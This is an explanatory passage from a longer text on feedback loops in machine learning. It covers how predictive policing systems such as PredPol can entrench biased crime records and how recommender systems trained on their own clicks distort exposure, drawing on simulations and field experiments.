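The hospital in the radiotherapy example knew which patients survived, even among those it had stopped treating. Police records are less complete because police record many offenses only if an officer is there to notice them. This is an example of selective observation, in which an organization records outcomes only where an earlier decision caused someone to look.

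Where police patrol can change crime records even when crime stays the same. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 drug offenses a month, and patrols notice one in five of the offenses where they are sent. If every patrol goes to the first neighborhood, officers record 20 offenses there and none in the second. Patrols can also deter crime, which makes the forecast performative, meaning that it affects the outcome it predicts. If patrols prevent a quarter of the offenses in the first neighborhood, 75 remain and officers record 15 of them. The first neighborhood then has fewer offenses than the second but still accounts for all the recorded crime.

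A predictive policing system uses past records to forecast where crime is most likely, and the police department sends patrols there. If the crimes those patrols record go into the next forecast, the loop closes. The best-known system is PredPol, also called Geolitica, whose developers adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into boxes 500 feet on a side. In the version they published, the predicted crime rate in box n at time t is

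λ_n(t) = μ_n + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − t_i))

where μ_n is the box's long-run background rate and the sum covers the earlier crimes recorded there, at times t_i. Each recorded crime raises the forecast by θω, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. The formula uses no information about the people who live in the box, but it also uses none about how many officers were there to record those crimes.

### Drug crime in Oakland

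Checking police records for bias requires a separate measure of crime, which rarely exists for a single city. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, built one for drug use in Oakland, California. They started with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics, and used a national health survey to estimate how many of them used drugs. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

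Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have directed extra patrols at Black residents at about twice the white rate, and at people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in every group. The algorithm reproduced a disparity already in the records. No feedback loop was involved, because the simulated patrols added nothing to those records.

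To simulate a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent patrols and included the extra crimes in later forecasts. The algorithm then estimated an increasingly high probability that most crime was in the places it had already selected. Because Lum and Isaac assumed the 20% rather than measuring it, the simulation shows how a loop could arise but not how strong one would be in Oakland.

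One objection is that people don't always take drugs where they live, so a map of where drug users live doesn't show where drug crime happens. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, which Lum co-wrote for HRDAG, a group that applies statistics to human rights, answers that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. It also points out that the feedback loop doesn't depend on the map. Even if the records were representative at first, the extra crimes police discovered in the targeted places would skew them.

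### Patrols as draws from an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out how such a loop behaves in the long run. Their model is an urn with a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day they draw a ball at random, put it back, and send one officer to the matching area. They add another ball of that color whenever the officer finds a crime. The share of red balls is both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the patrol.

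The officer's destination is drawn at random in proportion to each area's estimated share of crime, so the area with more recorded crime doesn't get every patrol. This is sampling, rather than always choosing the most likely answer. Sampling was enough to keep the proportions right in the health-care photographs, but it isn't enough here because the draw also determines which area can add to the data.

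Suppose crime is equally common in the two areas. The share of red balls eventually settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the starting counts. If the urn starts with n_A red and n_B black balls, the final share follows a Beta(n_A, n_B) distribution, whose average is n_A/(n_A + n_B). With one ball of each color, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With 609 red and 379 black balls, the share will almost certainly end up within 5 points of 62%, although the correct share is 50%. The loop gain, as defined in the photo-tagging equation, is 1, so an early imbalance doesn't fade however much data the police collect.

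Now suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If patrols are split evenly, B produces 11 new records for every 10 from A. Once patrols are split 11 to 10 in favor of B, it produces 121 for every 100 from A. B's share of new records is always larger than its share of patrols, so the split can't stabilize while both areas are patrolled. Ensign and colleagues proved that, in their urn model, B eventually gets all the patrols as long as each area starts with at least one ball.

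The proof is about the very long run. If the urn starts with equal counts, A's records must grow about a thousandfold under the same rules before B gets even two thirds of the patrols. A bigger difference in crime rates speeds up the shift, as does discarding old records, which make the estimate slower to change.

Ensign and colleagues also applied the urn to the two parts of Oakland with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 in one and 379 in the other. Using Lum and Isaac's data, they set the true rates at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the correct share of patrols for the first area is 3.69/(3.69 + 2.82), or 56.7%. They gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. When they updated the urn only with crimes that officers discovered, the first area's share of patrols rose to 100%.

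Police also learn of crimes from residents, who report them wherever the officer happens to be. Suppose reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, and let x be the first area's share of patrols. The share settles where new records have the same proportions as the patrols:

x = 3.69(1 + x) / [3.69(1 + x) + 2.82(2 − x)]

In the factor (1 + x), the 1 represents residents' reports from the first area, which arrive every day, and the x represents officers' discoveries there, which require a visit. The second area's factor is 1 + (1 − x), or 2 − x. The solution is x = 59.9%, which is 3.2 points too high.

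Reports from residents therefore limit what would otherwise be a runaway loop. If patrols started in the correct proportions, the first area would have 58.9% of the new records, an error of 2.2 percentage points. Around that level, about 32% of any deviation in the patrols passes into the next records. The photo-tagging formula gives a final deviation of 2.2/(1 − 0.32), or 3.2 percentage points.

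### Discounting for patrols

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that filters the data and leaves the forecasting algorithm alone. If 80% of patrols go to the first area, the department discards a random 80% of the crimes that officers discover there, and 20% of those they discover in the second area. In the Oakland example, the average number of discovered crimes kept per day is

first area: 0.8 × 3.69 × 0.2 = 0.59

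second area: 0.2 × 2.82 × 0.8 = 0.45

The patrol shares, 0.8 and 0.2, appear in both products and cancel out. The first area therefore accounts for 56.7% of the remaining records, which is the correct figure, and would do so under any other split of the patrols. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled. Residents' reports need no discount because they don't depend on where the officer went.

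The correction also helped PredPol's own algorithm. Over 300 simulated years, its uncorrected forecasts for the two areas varied widely from one run to the next and didn't settle at the correct proportions. With the correction, the forecasts still fluctuated a lot, but around the correct proportions.

But the correction adjusts only for how often officers visit an area, not for what they do there. If officers in the first area search twice as many people per patrol and so find drugs twice as often, the doubling remains in the data after the correction for the number of patrols. Ensign and colleagues assume that discoveries and reports both track the true crime rate, and acknowledge that their solution might fail if they don't.

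It also can't recover information about places officers never visit. If 99% of patrols go to one of two areas, the department discards 99% of the discoveries there and has to wait for rare visits to the other. The department must also know where its officers have been and which crimes they discovered themselves. The large American jurisdiction in Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023), for example, didn't keep data on the location of its patrol cars.

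### Crimes that victims report

Companies that sell these systems have objected that the research on drug arrests doesn't apply to them. PredPol says it uses neither drug offenses nor arrests, and the makers of HunchLab, a competing system, say their crime data come from victims' reports.

The objection is a good one as far as the loop is concerned. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police on the scene about 6%. In the Oakland urn with equal weights, about a third of the records come from patrols. If only 6% came from patrols, the first area would end up with 57.1% of the patrols, just 0.4 percentage points too many. But the 6% is an average over many kinds of crime, and the share is probably much higher for offenses with no victim to report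 them.

HRDAG replies that the Oakland data were crime reports, including incidents that didn't lead to an arrest. More importantly, it argues that residents' reports are biased too, because people in some neighborhoods call the police more readily than in others. Such bias could lead a system to send patrols to the wrong places even without a feedback loop in which the patrols' activity enters its data.

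*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested this possibility with a simulation based on Bogotá, Colombia. The city's chamber of commerce had asked roughly 10,000 residents whether they had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. Across 19 districts, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%.

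Akpinar and colleagues generated six years of artificial crimes that matched these rates, then deleted the unreported ones. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day it chose as hot spots the 50 one-kilometer squares with the most predicted crime. The same model trained on all the crimes, reported or not, put about the right number of hot spots in each district.

| District | Victims | Victims who report | Predicted hot spots, as a share of the true number |
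|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 20.4% |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 126.1% |

Usaquén had the highest rate of victims in the city and the lowest rate of reporting. By the survey's figures, it had about 10% of Bogotá's victims and 6% of the reports, so under-reporting reduced its share of recorded crime by roughly two fifths. But it lost four fifths of its hot spots. Choosing only the top 50 squares enlarged the bias in the reports, because a square just below the cut-off gets no extra patrols. The hiring cut-off enlarged a small difference between applicants in a similar way.

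A city that knows what share of crime is reported in each district could divide the district's forecast by that share. When Akpinar and colleagues tried this, most districts got about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. The adjustment multiplies every square in a district by the same number, so it can't show which squares had the most unreported crime. Finding that out would take a separate survey for each of hundreds of small areas.

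Few cities have even district-level surveys. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) tries to work without them by comparing each area's reports with those of areas that have similar crime records. Auditors could use unusual patterns to decide where to look, but not to estimate how much crime is missing from the reports.

### The Los Angeles trial

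The simulations rely on assumptions about how patrols affect the records. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examines what officers did in a randomized trial. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a daily map of 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. Each map came from either the algorithm behind PredPol or a human crime analyst, chosen at random, and the officers didn't know which. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and the algorithm used reported crimes, not arrests.

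Across the divisions as a whole, the ethnic mix of the people arrested was about the same on both kinds of day (p = 0.70). That comparison could hardly have shown anything else, because fewer than one arrest in 20 took place inside a box. The arrests inside the boxes are more informative:

| Division | Who chose the boxes | Black | Latino | White | Arrests per 100 reported crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
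| Foothill | Analyst | 2 | 23 | 8 | 14.9 |
| Foothill | Algorithm | 9 | 37 | 15 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | Analyst | 9 | 19 | 6 | 7.0 |
| North Hollywood | Algorithm | 15 | 31 | 11 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | Analyst | 71 | 25 | 6 | 10.3 |
| Southwest | Algorithm | 158 | 44 | 6 | 10.7 |

The North Hollywood figures for the algorithm are adjusted because it was used on fewer days. Arrests were nearly twice as common in the algorithm's boxes, but many more crimes were reported there, so arrests per crime were lower or about the same. The ethnic mix again did not differ significantly (p = 0.40).

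The sample is too small to rule out a difference, though. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of those arrested in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. This gap could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a real increase of more than 10 points. The trial didn't count stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

The baseline was the human analysts, so the result doesn't show whether the analysts' choices were fair. Brantingham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with. In a different simulation from 2018, a team led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The news organization The Markup (2021) reports that the team found a way to reduce the gap with some loss of accuracy, and that the company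 didn't adopt it.

The trial also couldn't detect a loop that builds up through retraining. Each division switched between the two methods from day to day, so both contributed to the same crime records. If the algorithm's patrols had distorted those records, the distortion would probably have affected the analysts' maps too, and comparing the two kinds of day would have missed it. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the trial's researchers didn't examine where patrols concentrated after long use of the algorithm.

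### What patrols do to crime and to records

Jabri measured one part of the feedback loop, how sending officers to a box affects the crimes recorded there. In November 2019, the police in a jurisdiction of more than a million people added two kinds of burglary to PredPol's inputs, which changed the boxes officers saw. PredPol kept calculating boxes from the old inputs but didn't send them to anyone. Jabri could therefore compare boxes officers were told to patrol with boxes the algorithm would have chosen but officers never saw.

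The effect depended on the kind of crime. Sending officers to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or nearly 30%, and Jabri found no sign that the crime had moved nearby. But reports of gunfire rose, possibly because officers heard shots themselves or because residents were more willing to call when police were near. Traffic incidents also rose, though the evidence is weak.

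These results mean that the loop runs in different directions for different crimes. Where patrols deter burglary, they lower the next forecast for the same box, so the loop gain is negative and the system tends to move patrols around. Where patrols mainly add to the records, the gain is positive and patrols keep returning. PredPol's inputs in this jurisdiction included reports of gunfire but not traffic incidents, so the loop for gunfire was at least partly closed.

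The effect on arrests also differed by race, even for crimes that patrols deterred. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in the patrolled boxes, but arrests of Black people didn't fall proportionally. The evidence for this difference was weak in the patrolled boxes alone (p = 0.085) and stronger when Jabri included the boxes around them (p = 0.019).

The Markup had less detailed data but covered far more places. Its reporters analyzed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American cities and counties, which the company had left on an unsecured server. The areas with the most predictions had larger shares of Black and Latino residents than their jurisdictions as a whole. In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most white residents lived in areas with fewer predictions than the median or none, while the same was true of most Black residents in only four. Because the analysis used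 population as its baseline, it shows who would have been exposed to extra patrols, but not whether the predictions matched the true rate of crime.

Eleven of the police departments gave The Markup arrest records. In the areas that PredPol targeted, officers made arrests at the same rate whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. This is consistent with the doubling of arrests in Los Angeles, because the trial compared different places, while The Markup compared the same places on different days. The result suggests that the feedback loop through arrests was weak in these departments, but officers may have ignored many of the predictions, and hardly any department released data on how they responded.

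### Baltimore and current use

None of these field studies followed a system through repeated retraining, so the evidence on its effects still comes from simulations. The most detailed recent simulation, by Semsar and colleagues, uses records from Baltimore, where police began using predictive tools around 2018. It compares PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot policing, an older method in which police send officers to the peaks on a smoothed map of past crimes.

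On each of 300 simulated days, the method being tested assigned 40 or 400 officers to neighborhoods. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in their assigned neighborhood, so two officers would detect 75% of crimes and three would detect 88%. In half of the eight scenarios, residents also reported 40% of crimes. The method then used the detected and reported crimes in the next day's forecast.

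PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight scenarios. In five, it also had the smallest average difference between the shares of patrols that Black and white neighborhoods received. But its patrols became less evenly spread among neighborhoods over time in all eight scenarios. Hot-spot policing's patrols did so in six when it used the last month of records and in three when it used a year or more. PredPol's advantage might therefore disappear in a longer simulation. The comparison also shows that the loop can occur without machine learning, such as when a department puts pins in a map and patrols the clusters.

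The direction of the bias depended on which crimes PredPol learned from, and it didn't always match the Oakland research. Patrols shifted toward Black neighborhoods when PredPol learned from aggravated assaults, but toward white neighborhoods in most scenarios when it learned from all recorded crimes. The shifts were also less steady than in the urn, because the simulation used real crimes, whose locations changed during the year. Semsar and colleagues treated the police records as a complete list of crimes. They also used one reporting rate for the whole city and left out deterrence, so the simulation doesn't account for uneven reporting like that in Bogotá or a drop in crime like the one Jabri measured.

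Police forces still use forecasts of this kind. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites a knife-crime model deployed by West Midlands Police in England. It lists feedback loops among the risks, especially for offenses that officers discover through stop and search.

Some newer systems rely more than PredPol did on what officers find. A 404 Media investigation, quoted in a September 2026 Techdirt post, found that the US Border Patrol runs units that analyze Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass what they find to local police, who then pull over drivers they don't suspect of any specific crime. If the units learn from the results of these stops, their data will cover only the drivers they chose. Burglary victims can report crimes on streets that officers don't patrol, but nobody is likely to report what was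 in a car that the police didn't stop.

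## Recommender systems that learn from clicks they caused

A website that recommends films, products or posts also collects data mainly about the items it showed. Its recommender system scores every item for each user and shows the highest-scoring ones. It records what the user clicks, watches or buys, and developers train the next version on those records. In a common method called matrix factorization, training assigns a short list of numbers to each user and each item. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so the score is high when a user's numbers match an item's.

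People click on a film only if they notice it as well as want it, and its position on the page strongly affects whether they notice it. Click records therefore measure interest only indirectly, and researchers call the resulting distortion exposure bias.

### Two equally good films

Suppose a website shows two films to 1,000 visitors a day. Everyone notices the film in first place, half notice the film in second place, and 20% of those who notice a film click on it. On the first day the site has no data and happens to put film A first.

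| | Film A, first place | Film B, second place |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who notice it each day | 1,000 | 500 |
| Clicks each day | 200 | 100 |
| Clicks after 30 days | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Clicks per display | 20% | 10% |

If the site ranks films by their clicks, film A stays first. After a month, it appears twice as popular in all the data, and more data will only make this wrong estimate more precise. Even if film B were better and 30% of the people who noticed it clicked, it would stay second, because its 150 clicks a day would still be fewer than film A's. Sorting also enlarges small differences, much as the hiring cut-off did. If the films had started with equal exposure, a lead of one click would have given one of them twice the audience from then on.

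The site can separate interest from exposure by tossing a coin for each visitor to decide which film goes first. Each film then gets about 150 clicks a day. The site can also measure the effect of position, because each film gets clicks from 20% of visitors when it is listed first and 10% when it is listed second.

Once the site knows how position affects attention, it can correct its older records by inverse-probability weighting, which counts each click as 1 divided by the chance that the visitor noticed the item:

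estimated interest = (1/N) × Σ (click / e)

Here N is the number of displays, "click" is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and e is the chance of noticing. Film B's 100 clicks count as 200, which gives the correct estimate of 20%. Ensign and colleagues' correction for police patrols uses the same principle.

Weighting fails for items that nobody could have seen, because e is then zero. It is unreliable for items that few people saw. If only 1% of visitors noticed a film at the bottom of the page, it would get about two clicks a day, and each would count as 100, so one click more or less would change the estimated interest by 10 percentage points. The method also assumes that position affects only attention. If people click the top item because they trust the ranking, the weights need to account for that too.

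### Simulations of the loop

Real websites have thousands of items and millions of users, so researchers have mostly studied the loop in simulations. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users, each of whom chose one new item at every step. Users had fixed tastes and knew, on average, 98% of how much they would like an item before choosing it. They still gave less weight to items in lower positions, multiplying their expected liking for an item in place n by n^(−0.8), so an item counted 57% as much in second place as in first, and 16% as much in tenth.

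To measure how alike users became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the recommender identified as most similar. They calculated each pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users had chosen divided by the number that at least one of them had chosen. Two people who have each watched ten films, five of them the same, score 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items anyway, so the researchers compared each pair's score with the same pair's score under an ideal recommender that had exact information about everyone's tastes.

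When the recommender trained only once, users' choices became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. When it retrained at every step, their choices kept growing more similar, beyond the ideal level, but users didn't like them correspondingly more. This happened with all four realistic methods, which ranked items by popularity, content, friends' choices or matrix factorization, but not with random recommendations. Users whose choices suited them least, compared with the ideal, generally had the most excess similarity to other users. Tastes never changed in this simulation, so the loop affected only what people chose.

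In a preliminary test, weighting the data reduced the excess similarity and increased how much users liked their choices. Without such a correction, developers may not notice the problem, because they often test a new recommender on recorded choices. Recommenders tend to score better on these tests if they resemble the one in use when people made the choices. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a research website that recommends films using other people's ratings and has released its data for many such tests.

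In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues started with a million MovieLens ratings by 6,040 users. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender, let simulated users accept some of its suggestions, and added those films to the users' records. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three recommendation methods. Under the method with the steepest rise, the share of the catalog recommended to anyone also fell markedly.

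The loop affected women more than men. Men had supplied 75% of the ratings, and over the 20 rounds the mix of genres in women's records moved toward the original mix for all users. Women's records also drifted further from their starting point than men's did. Mansoury and colleagues point out that these changes are in the system's records of people, not in their actual tastes.

Part of the result follows from the assumptions. The simulated users accepted films according to their place in the list alone, so they couldn't reject a popular film that didn't suit them. The paper also gives a short mathematical argument. If the recommended films are more popular than those in the data by an average of θ, adding K new records to D old ones raises the average popularity by

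K·θ / (D + K)

Adding 10,000 ratings to a million, for example, raises it by about 1% of θ. The argument assumes θ is positive in every round, so it shows how a tendency to recommend popular films accumulates in the data, but not that every recommender has that tendency. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes similar findings on popularity from other simulation studies.

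### When clicking changes what people like

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that users' tastes are fixed. In its simulation, a user's interest in an item is a number μ, and the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). For about half the items, each click raises μ by a small step, and ignoring the item lowers μ by the same step. When μ is 1, the chance of a click is 73%, so interest tends to rise, which makes the next click more likely. For the other items, the step is negative, so clicking reduces interest, as when someone tires of a song.

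At each of 5,000 steps, each of the five recommenders showed the user 5 of 100 items. Four of them quickly narrowed both their recommendations and the user's strongest interests to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with clicks. The fifth, which chose items at random, also changed the user's interests, but much more slowly. A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly pushed them to extremes faster than two that had to learn them from clicks and sometimes tried other items.

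Adding a little randomness to the recommender that had accurate information about the user's interests sped up the change, because the recommender found items that influenced the user more strongly. Adding more randomness slowed the change down. The best remedy was to keep exposing the user to random items while steadily adding new ones, so that no item appeared often enough to dominate.

Whether interest can run away depends on how people react, which the simulation assumes. In the simplest version of the model, interest follows

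μ(t+1) = (1 + k)·μ(t) + b

where k and b describe the user's reaction to seeing the item. This is the photo-tagging equation with a loop gain of 1 + k. If the gain is between −1 and 1, interest settles however often the item appears. Jiang and colleagues also proved a more general result, that interest in an endlessly repeated item will at some point go beyond any limit. It requires only that high interest always has some chance of rising further and low interest some chance of falling further. But such an excursion might take an extremely long time and then reverse. A permanent departure requires a consistent push away from the middle, and the paper has no data on whether real users experience one.

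### Calibrated recommendations

A recommender can also narrow what people see without a feedback loop. *Calibrated recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of someone who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. Suppose the site has 100 unwatched films in each genre and can't tell which ones within a genre this person would prefer. Each romance film then has a 0.7% chance of being watched next, and each action film 0.3%. A list of ten romance films has a 7% chance of including the next film, compared with 5.8% for a list of seven romance and three action films, so a system that maximizes accuracy leaves out action altogether. As with the nurses, this happens because the most probable choices all come from the majority.

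Steck, who worked at Netflix, calls a list calibrated if it reflects a person's past interests in their original proportions, here seven romance films and three action films. His method reorders the recommender's suggestions after scoring. As Kaya and Bridge (2019), in *A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations*, describe it, the system builds the list one film at a time, each time adding the film with the highest value of

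(1 − λ) × relevance + λ × calibration

At λ = 0 only the original scores count, and at λ = 1 only the genre proportions count. The calibration term uses the KL divergence between the genre proportions in the person's history and those in the list. In this example, the divergence is 0.15 for nine romance films and one action film, 0.03 for eight and two, and zero for seven and three.

Calibration prevents the list from exaggerating a person's viewing history, but it doesn't separate the person's own preferences from the effects of earlier recommendations. Suppose a person likes both genres equally but watched 70% romance because the site showed 70% romance. A calibrated list will keep showing 70%, and if the person keeps choosing in proportion to what the site shows, the imbalance will stay the same. The loop gain is 1, as it was in the urn model of two neighborhoods with equal crime. Correcting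 the imbalance would require random exposure or weighting.

Related methods calibrate the popularity of recommended items instead of their genres. In *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation* (2023), Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues tested one such method with real users and reported that it could address popularity bias while maintaining interest and engagement.

### Twitter's chronological control group

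A click on a recommendation doesn't prove that the recommendation changed anything. Someone who looks up winter gloves on Amazon may click on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) uses this example to explain why studies that counted clicks probably overstated the effect of recommenders when they credited them with roughly 10% to 30% of site activity and revenue. Finding the real effect requires a comparison with what people would have done without the recommendations.

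Twitter, now X, had a control group of users with chronological feeds. Huszár and colleagues compared this group, which had nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the personalized feed. Between April 1 and August 15, 2020, they measured the reach of posts from 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries.

All the major parties had an amplification ratio above 0%, so personalization helped their politicians reach more people. In six countries, the largest mainstream right-wing party gained more than its left-wing counterpart. The gap was widest in Canada, where the ratio was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Germany's two parties didn't differ significantly. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country.

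Yet when Huszár and colleagues calculated the ratio for each politician separately, they found no significant link with party. Both results can be true because reach counts each person once, so a party's ratio depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose personalization doubles the audience of each of a party's two politicians from 10% of users to 20%. If the two politicians always reach the same people, the party's reach also doubles, an amplification of 100%. If they reach the same people in chronological feeds but different people in personalized ones, the party's reach rises from 10% to 40%, an amplification of 300%.

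The effects of personalization may be larger than these ratios, because people with chronological feeds still saw posts that users of the personalized feed had shared. The ratios measure who saw the posts, and the data don't show whether anyone's opinions changed.

### Switching the feed on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also measured opinions in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who kept their original feed.

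| Outcome after seven weeks | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. Neither switch detectably changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

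The first 100 posts in each person's two feeds help explain the direction of the change. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were about 3% more common. The share of posts by political activists rose from 21.5% in the chronological feed to 27.3% in the algorithmic one, while the share by news organizations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%.

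Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching the algorithm off had no effect because people kept following accounts they had found through it. They found that a chronological feed for people who had switched the algorithm on would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Seven weeks of recommendations had therefore changed the chronological feed, which researchers use as a neutral baseline, as in the Knight First Amendment Institute's simulation. Comparing algorithmic and chronological feeds after years of use would miss this part of the algorithm's effect.

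The explanation could also account for the result of an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. But people who had chosen X's chronological feed before the experiment may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't measure, and may be easier to influence. The effects are also specific to X in 2023. They still provide a lower limit on X's performative power over these users, because the company could have made larger changes than this switch.

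### Bots that copy real viewers

YouTube viewers have no equivalent chronological feed, so researchers have used other baselines. Many use bots, automated accounts that watch chosen videos and record what the platform recommends. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* describes 323 such tests, in which accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos that favored one party, then six days following TikTok's recommendations. These tests can show whether a platform treats Democratic and Republican accounts differently, but not what a real person with the same history would have watched next.

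Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, added that comparison. They took the viewing histories of 125 users from the browsing records of a large American panel, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. Four bots watched the first 60 videos in a user's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos from that history, while the other three each chose their next 60 by a fixed rule, such as always playing the top recommendation. The bots took two or three days in early 2023 to get through what had been months of viewing.

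For people who watched mostly centrist videos, following recommendations made little difference. For heavy viewers of far-right videos, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with clearly less partisan videos than the person had chosen. A further experiment tested how quickly recommendations adapt. When bots with a far-right history began copying a centrist viewer, far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

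Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that recommendations, if anything, moderate what people watch. That is true relative to each person's own viewing, but YouTube influenced that baseline too. The real users had also been watching with recommendations beside every video, and YouTube may have introduced them to some of the channels they preferred in 2022.

An average can also hide differences in how people use the list. If 3 of 30 recommended videos are far-right, a bot that picks at random will mostly watch other things. A person looking for far-right videos could pick those three every time and find more such videos than by searching. The experiment left out people's choices, so it can't rule out this combined effect of choices and recommendations. It also can't test claims about YouTube before 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce viewing of what it called borderline content.

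### Twenty-three minutes in a filter bubble

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether partisan recommendations change people's minds. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, people watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, a balanced system offered two videos on each side of the issue, while a slanted system offered three on the same side as the video just watched and one on the other. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

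Under the slanted system, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than under the balanced system, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. The slant had little effect on policy opinions. On a scale from 0 to 1, most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05, both in the same experiment. The survey questions could detect larger changes, because among moderates the choice of the first video did shift opinions.

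The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", a sequence of ever more extreme videos. Liu and colleagues had to build these sequences themselves, because YouTube's recommendations tended to become slightly more moderate after an extreme video. They again found little effect on attitudes, but stress that their experiments can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or on small groups of susceptible people. The seven-week experiment on X suggests that longer exposure could matter, although it also involved a different platform, different topics and changes in whom people followed.

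### What people say they value

People may click on things they don't want to see more of. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 about their values. A language model then rated how strongly the posts in their feeds expressed each of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and personal freedom. Without changing anyone's feed, the researchers took a snapshot of each one and recorded how people responded to posts over the next 24 hours.

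The researchers compared rankings of the values using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.30 between a person's own values and those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 between a person's values and those the algorithm made more prominent. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a repeat of the study, the Republican figure was slightly positive.

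Replies may be part of the reason. The posts people liked or reposted tended to match their values, but the posts Democrats replied to were, on average, slightly opposed to theirs. Replies made up only 6.8% of responses, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, 7 replies count for about twice as much as 93 likes. If people reply to posts that anger them, the algorithm will show them more such posts, which will attract more replies. Epstein and colleagues say this loop still needs a causal test. They had only 961 responses from 149 people.

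The same feed can therefore amplify a kind of post by one standard and reduce it by another. Suppose angry political posts make up 30% of someone's feed:

| Compared with | Share of angry political posts | Result for a feed with 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A chronological feed of the accounts they follow | 20% | Amplified by half |
| The posts they clicked on in the past | 40% | Reduced by a quarter |
| The mix they say they want | 10% | Tripled |

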